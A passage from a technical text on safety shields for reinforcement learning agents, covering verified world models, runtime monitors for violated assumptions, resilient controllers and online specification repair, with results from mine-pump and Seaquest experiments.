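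Ashok and colleagues note that earlier reinforcement learning for stochastic games had no PAC bounds, and their algorithm provides them for reaching a target once. Loops can sustain false estimates. If a robot waits at B, the value of waiting is the value of B, so an estimate that is too high stays too high. Their algorithm therefore lowers a loop's estimate to the best result the robot can get by leaving the loop. In a game, it may do this only if the opponent has no reason to leave the loop first.

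With the reward described here, this approach could in principle decide whether the robot can keep returning with probability 1. But it still needs p_min and an opponent that uses all its moves during training. If the training forklift never discovers the move from C to T, the robot may learn to drive back and forth between D and C and never fail in training. An engineer should therefore treat the learned strategy as a proposal and check it against the arena, for example with ranks.

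### The dispute over verified world models

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs about a model of the world. Their approach has three components: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. They argue that the usual alternative, testing a system before release, is not enough for safety-critical uses.

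"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each type would provide. At level 4, the model is a formally verified abstraction of fundamental physical laws. At level 5, there is no model, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds. Neither level would solve the warehouse robot's problem, because physical laws allow a driver to park across the aisle forever, and in some possible worlds the robot cannot return to the depot.

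In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that some proposals would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

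Martinez Suñe, who also worked on the value-function certificates, replied to Dickson that the programme does not depend on a failure rate of zero. A specification can allow a small probability of harm, as long as the verifier can bound it. This answer works for a task of limited length, but not for a goal that must recur forever, because any constant risk per circuit makes eventual failure certain.

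The argument continued in the comments on a longer reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything people might do. Another called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

A model that allows people to do anything physically possible is sound and easy to write, but it is useful for only some requirements, which may include some safety requirements. For example, a robot that stands still whenever a person could come near it will not run anyone over, but it cannot return to the depot while it is standing still. For a recurring goal, the engineer has to assume that people eventually get out of the way, and no proof about the robot can establish that assumption. The critics' objection is therefore stronger for recurring goals than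 for safety.

Later work has improved the verifier more than the world model. The complete certificates of Abate and Ichtchenko, partly funded by the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, apply to systems whose transition probabilities are given. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) proposes writing the world model as a program and verifying that it follows declared rules exactly. Planning with the program then adds no prediction error, but the declared rules may be wrong, and so may perception, which translates camera images into the program's symbols. For example, if the rules omit a parked forklift, the verified program will omit it too. The approach is therefore most convincing for environments built from explicit rules, such as software and communication protocols.

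Monitoring a system during operation can be useful even if its guarantee is real, though the commenter who found the claim laughable argued otherwise. The agent is guaranteed to reach its goal only if the environment stays within the model. Monitoring can sometimes detect that the environment has left the model, which the proof cannot do.

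## Detecting broken assumptions and repairing the shield

A monitor is a program that compares the environment's behaviour with the assumptions while the agent runs. It can detect some violations immediately, but others never show up in a finite record.

### What a monitor can detect

If an assumption restricts single moves, the monitor only has to check whether each move is on the arena's list. For example, if the list has no move from A to A and the forklift parks at A, the monitor reports the violation after one move. But prompt detection isn't always enough. When the loose drain cover sends the robot from D to T, the monitor reports the unlisted move at once, but the robot is already stuck.

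The monitor also depends on the software that translates sensor readings into the variables of the specification. If a faulty methane sensor always reads zero, the monitor will never report methane.

No finite record can violate a recurring assumption, such as "every blockage eventually ends". As Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, if an expected event has not happened yet, we may just not have waited long enough. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel therefore use a weak form of "eventually" that counts as true on a finite record if the event could still happen after the record ends, so every finite record satisfies every recurring assumption.

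An engineer can instead monitor a deadline, such as a limit of 47 extra moves on any blockage. But a missed deadline doesn't show that the recurring assumption is false, because the forklift may still move on later.

The engineer can also use a statistical test. Suppose earlier measurements suggested that the aisle clears with probability at least 0.1 per step. If that still holds, a blockage outlasts 66 steps with probability below 0.1 percent, so a longer one is strong evidence that the 0.1 figure no longer holds. It is not evidence against the recurring assumption, because an aisle that clears with probability 0.001 per step would usually stay blocked that long too, and the robot would still keep returning forever with probability 1.

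For the mine pump, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues suggest a warning when a long time has passed without two consecutive methane-free steps. In their simulation, the chance that no such pair occurs in the 50 steps after a step with methane is about 1 in 50,000, so a limit of 50 steps would cause few false warnings. The warning would alert an engineer but not change the shield.

### What remains of the guarantee

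Once the environment breaks a movement rule, anything the agent does satisfies its specification, if the formula is read literally. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving planes altogether and still meet its specification. A synthesis tool may exploit this freedom, for instance to make a circuit smaller.

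The strict version of GR(1) requires the agent to follow its movement rules until the environment breaks one of its own. But the agent only has to keep reaching its recurring goals if the environment obeys its rules forever, so even one harmless violation removes that requirement.

The solved game often supports a stronger conclusion than the formula. If the token is still in the winning region after a violation, and the environment follows the rules from then on, the memoryless winning strategy wins from the new position. Any finite number of such violations therefore does not prevent the agent from winning. For example, a forklift that parks at A for an hour and then moves on delays the robot, but the robot can still keep returning forever. After each violation, a monitor should check whether the new position is in the winning region. T is outside that region.

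This helps only if the controller has a sensible response to the unexpected move. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues allow every action after such a move, and a synthesized state machine may not define a response to a move that its specification rules out.

### Strategies that survive some violations

One remedy is to add recovery transitions to a finished controller. They specify a response to an environment move that the assumptions forbid, whenever some response still allows all the guarantees to be met. The controller's normal behaviour stays the same, which can be a disadvantage. If the robot drives along the edge of a stairwell and the specification wrongly assumes that it cannot slip sideways, it falls at the first slip, and no recovery transition can help.

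Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu developed a method that also changes the normal behaviour. Their controllers are k-resilient, meaning they meet their guarantees if at most k violations of the movement rules occur between quiet periods long enough for recovery. *DCSYNTH* (2017) specifies the required length b of a quiet period and calls the property k,b-resilience. If each slip moves the robot one cell towards the stairwell, a robot that keeps k free cells between itself and the edge survives k slips. It then needs k quiet moves to return to its lane, plus enough time to reach its goal.

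In the warehouse, the robot's usual strategy is already k-resilient for every k if the only violation is an extra move at A. If quiet periods last three moves and at most k violations occur between them, the robot returns to the depot within k + 3 moves. The limit is the same if we assume instead that no blockage lasts more than k extra moves.

Tolerating more violations of one assumption can mean tolerating fewer of another. Ehlers and Topcu's method lists every combination of tolerances in which one cannot be raised without lowering another. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) describes a similar trade-off between the number of disturbances a controller can withstand and how well it otherwise performs.

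The number of tolerated violations can also reveal a mistake in the specification. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a robot must reach a region one cell away from an obstacle without hitting the obstacle. The analysis found that the robot could tolerate five violations, rather than the expected one. After the designer added a missing guarantee, the number fell to one.

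When the environment breaks an assumption, the system sometimes cannot keep every guarantee. Robust synthesis then tries to keep the system's violations in proportion to the environment's. For example, suppose an arbiter must answer two clients immediately but never both at once, and its specification assumes that they never make requests at the same time. If they do, the arbiter should ignore one request and then continue as normal. For safety rules, a tool can count the steps in which each side breaks its rules and limit the ratio. This doesn't work for recurring conditions, because no particular step violates them.

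Another version requires that if the environment breaks its movement rules only finitely often, the agent breaks its own only finitely often. The agent never knows which violation is the last, so it has to keep trying to recover. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that suits recurring goals better, because the agent must keep reaching them even if the environment breaks its movement rules infinitely often. Both versions still assume that the recurring assumptions hold.

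An engineer can also add the unexpected move to the arena and solve the game again, much as strategy templates allow a shield to adapt when an action fails. With the forklift parked at A, the robot cannot win from anywhere, a correct result that doesn't help it choose a move. The robot should still prefer A to C, because a driver will probably move the forklift eventually, whereas T is a dead end. An agent that cannot guarantee success should still try to succeed whenever the environment allows it, a principle Bloem and colleagues call "Never Give Up".

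### The repair loop

The method of Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues rewrites the specification while the agent is running. It builds on a repair algorithm by Buckworth and colleagues and uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with given examples.

1. A monitor detects that the environment has broken a movement rule, and the software pauses the agent's normal operation.
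2. The learning program receives the recorded sequence of events and weakens the assumptions until they allow it.
3. The synthesis tool Spectra checks whether the agent can still meet all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
4. If not, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees so that this counter-strategy no longer defeats the agent. This step may need several rounds.
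5. Spectra computes the new winning region, and the software builds a new shield from it.

In the mine, the repair starts when high water and methane occur together. The program removes the assumption that they never do, so the rules about water and methane now contradict each other. Logic alone does not determine which rule should give way. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the rule about water because running the pump near methane is highly dangerous. The new rule is

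G((high ∧ ¬methane) → X pump),

so the pump has to run after high water only if there was no methane.

The repaired specification has weaker assumptions, so it covers more environments, but its guarantees about the agent may also be weaker. Even a specification that assumes nothing and guarantees nothing meets all the formal conditions for a repair. The program accepts such a result only if every less drastic repair fails.

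### Results for the mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent, in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided. They then tested it in a mine where both could occur at once. The reward penalised energy costs, switching and high water. An episode counted as compliant if it satisfied the repaired water rule and the methane rule throughout. The table gives averages over 10 training runs for the learned policies.

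| Controller | Compliant episodes in training | Compliant episodes in the test | Average reward in the test | Steps overridden in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | none |
| Learned policy, static shield for both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learned policy, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Synthesized controller, repaired in advance | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | not applicable |

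When high water and methane coincided, the static shield had no permitted action left and allowed whatever action the policy chose. This put the agent outside the winning region in only about 1 percent of steps, but that was enough to break the methane rule in every test episode. Since one such step could cause an explosion, it makes sense to count the whole episode as a failure.

The adaptive shield achieved full compliance with little or no loss of reward compared with the static shield, since the difference between their rewards is within the range of chance. It also did much better than the synthesized controller, whose fixed strategy ignores energy prices.

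The comparison overstates the benefit of online repair. As long as high water and methane never coincide, the original and repaired water rules require the same behaviour. An engineer who had written the repaired rule at the start would have lost nothing in training and needed no repair, but the experiment did not include a learned policy with a shield that used the repaired rule from the start. Online repair is useful mainly for violations that nobody anticipated, and here the researchers chose the violation.

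The compliance figures also leave out the recurring goal of clearing high water. In this case, the repaired shield still guarantees that goal as long as periods of two consecutive steps without methane keep recurring, because that is enough time for the pump to clear the water.

### Results for Seaquest

The second experiment used a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must return to the surface before its oxygen runs out. The submarine starts each dive with 64 units of oxygen, uses one unit per step and can move up or down by 4 units of depth per step. The specification has four recurring goals: to rescue divers at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92. In the test, the submarine began using two units of oxygen per step once its supply fell to 48.

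The policies were trained with PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method. The table gives averages over five training runs. An episode counted as a success if the oxygen never ran out.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Average reward in the test | Steps overridden in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 19% | 0% | 0 | none |
| Shield that checks only the oxygen level | 100% | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
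| Static shield | 100% | 0% | 0 | 8% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 100% | 100% | 75.6 | 5% |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | 58.8 | 6% |

The rewards with the last two shields varied too much between runs to show which shield is better. Two other learning methods, which penalise violations during training but use no shield, also kept the oxygen above zero in almost every test step. The experiment therefore does not show that a repaired shield was necessary for safety.

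In the published log of one repair, the program removed the violated assumption, found the specification unrealizable, and deleted the recurring goals for the two deepest groups of divers. These goals were no longer achievable because a return trip to depth 68 takes 34 steps, which use 68 units of oxygen at the doubled rate, and the tank holds only 64. A return trip to depth 44 uses 44 units, so the two shallower goals remain.

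Half of the recurring goals therefore disappeared, but the success rate was still 100 percent. Georgescu and colleagues state that they measured success only by the oxygen rule, because their shield cannot enforce the rescue goals. A submarine that kept making short dives without ever reaching a diver would also have scored 100 percent.

### When the repair comes too late

A repaired specification may be realizable from the start of a play but not from the agent's current position. Suppose the submarine is at depth 60 with 20 units of oxygen left and needs 15 steps to reach the surface. At the normal rate of one unit per step, it arrives with 5 units to spare, and the original shield allows this. If the rate doubles at that moment, the submarine needs 30 units. The monitor detects the change at once, but no shield can get the submarine to the surface before its oxygen runs out.

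Before the software reports a successful repair, it should separately check that the new winning region contains the current position. Georgescu and colleagues state this as a corollary, arguing that the recorded events satisfy both the new assumptions and the new guarantees. But events can satisfy every rule so far and still lead to a position where a later violation is unavoidable. Realizability means that an agent using the new strategy from the start would have avoided such positions, but this agent has been acting under the old shield.

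The Seaquest test could not reveal this problem because the violation always came early. A submarine that has just used 16 of its 64 units can be no deeper than 64. Returning from there takes 16 steps, which use 32 units at the doubled rate, and the submarine still has 48.

The pause during repair can also be dangerous. In a simulation, time can stop while the software computes a new shield, but a real submarine would keep using oxygen. Georgescu and colleagues expect repairs to be fast enough to run during operation because GR(1) synthesis takes polynomial time, but that bound does not cover the search for new rules. A designer needs a safe fallback during the wait, such as switching the pump off or sending the submarine to the surface.

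### Choosing between repairs

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel criticise the earlier repair algorithm for stopping at the first solution it finds and for searching too narrow a range of formulas. When someone locked the bus in the arbiter example, the earlier algorithm deleted both the assumption that the bus is never locked and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. The resulting arbiter ignored the lock, although assuming that the bus is unlocked infinitely often would have been enough.

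The new method looks for several repairs and ranks them. If two repairs make the same assumptions, the one with stronger guarantees is better. Ranking is harder when one repair assumes more but also guarantees more, and some repairs cannot be compared without knowing the designer's priorities. In five case studies from the literature, the method found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees.

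This is a clear improvement for recurring goals, which the earlier algorithm may delete unnecessarily. But replacing "always" with "infinitely often" makes the assumption impossible for a monitor to check. If the bus stays locked forever, no finite record violates the new assumption, so the software never starts another repair.

On a finite arena, the number of repairs is limited because each violation of a movement rule forces the software to allow at least one move it had ruled out, and there are only finitely many such moves. After the last repair, an agent in the new winning region can keep reaching the remaining recurring goals forever if the recurring assumptions hold and a shield makes the agent return to those goals.

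In the warehouse, the first parked forklift could lead to a repair that adds the move from A to A and the assumption GF ¬A. The robot's guarantee would hold again from D, A and B. If the driver left the forklift in the aisle permanently, the specification would need no further repair and the robot would never return to the depot. An alarm after 50 moves would at least let the operator send someone to move the forklift.
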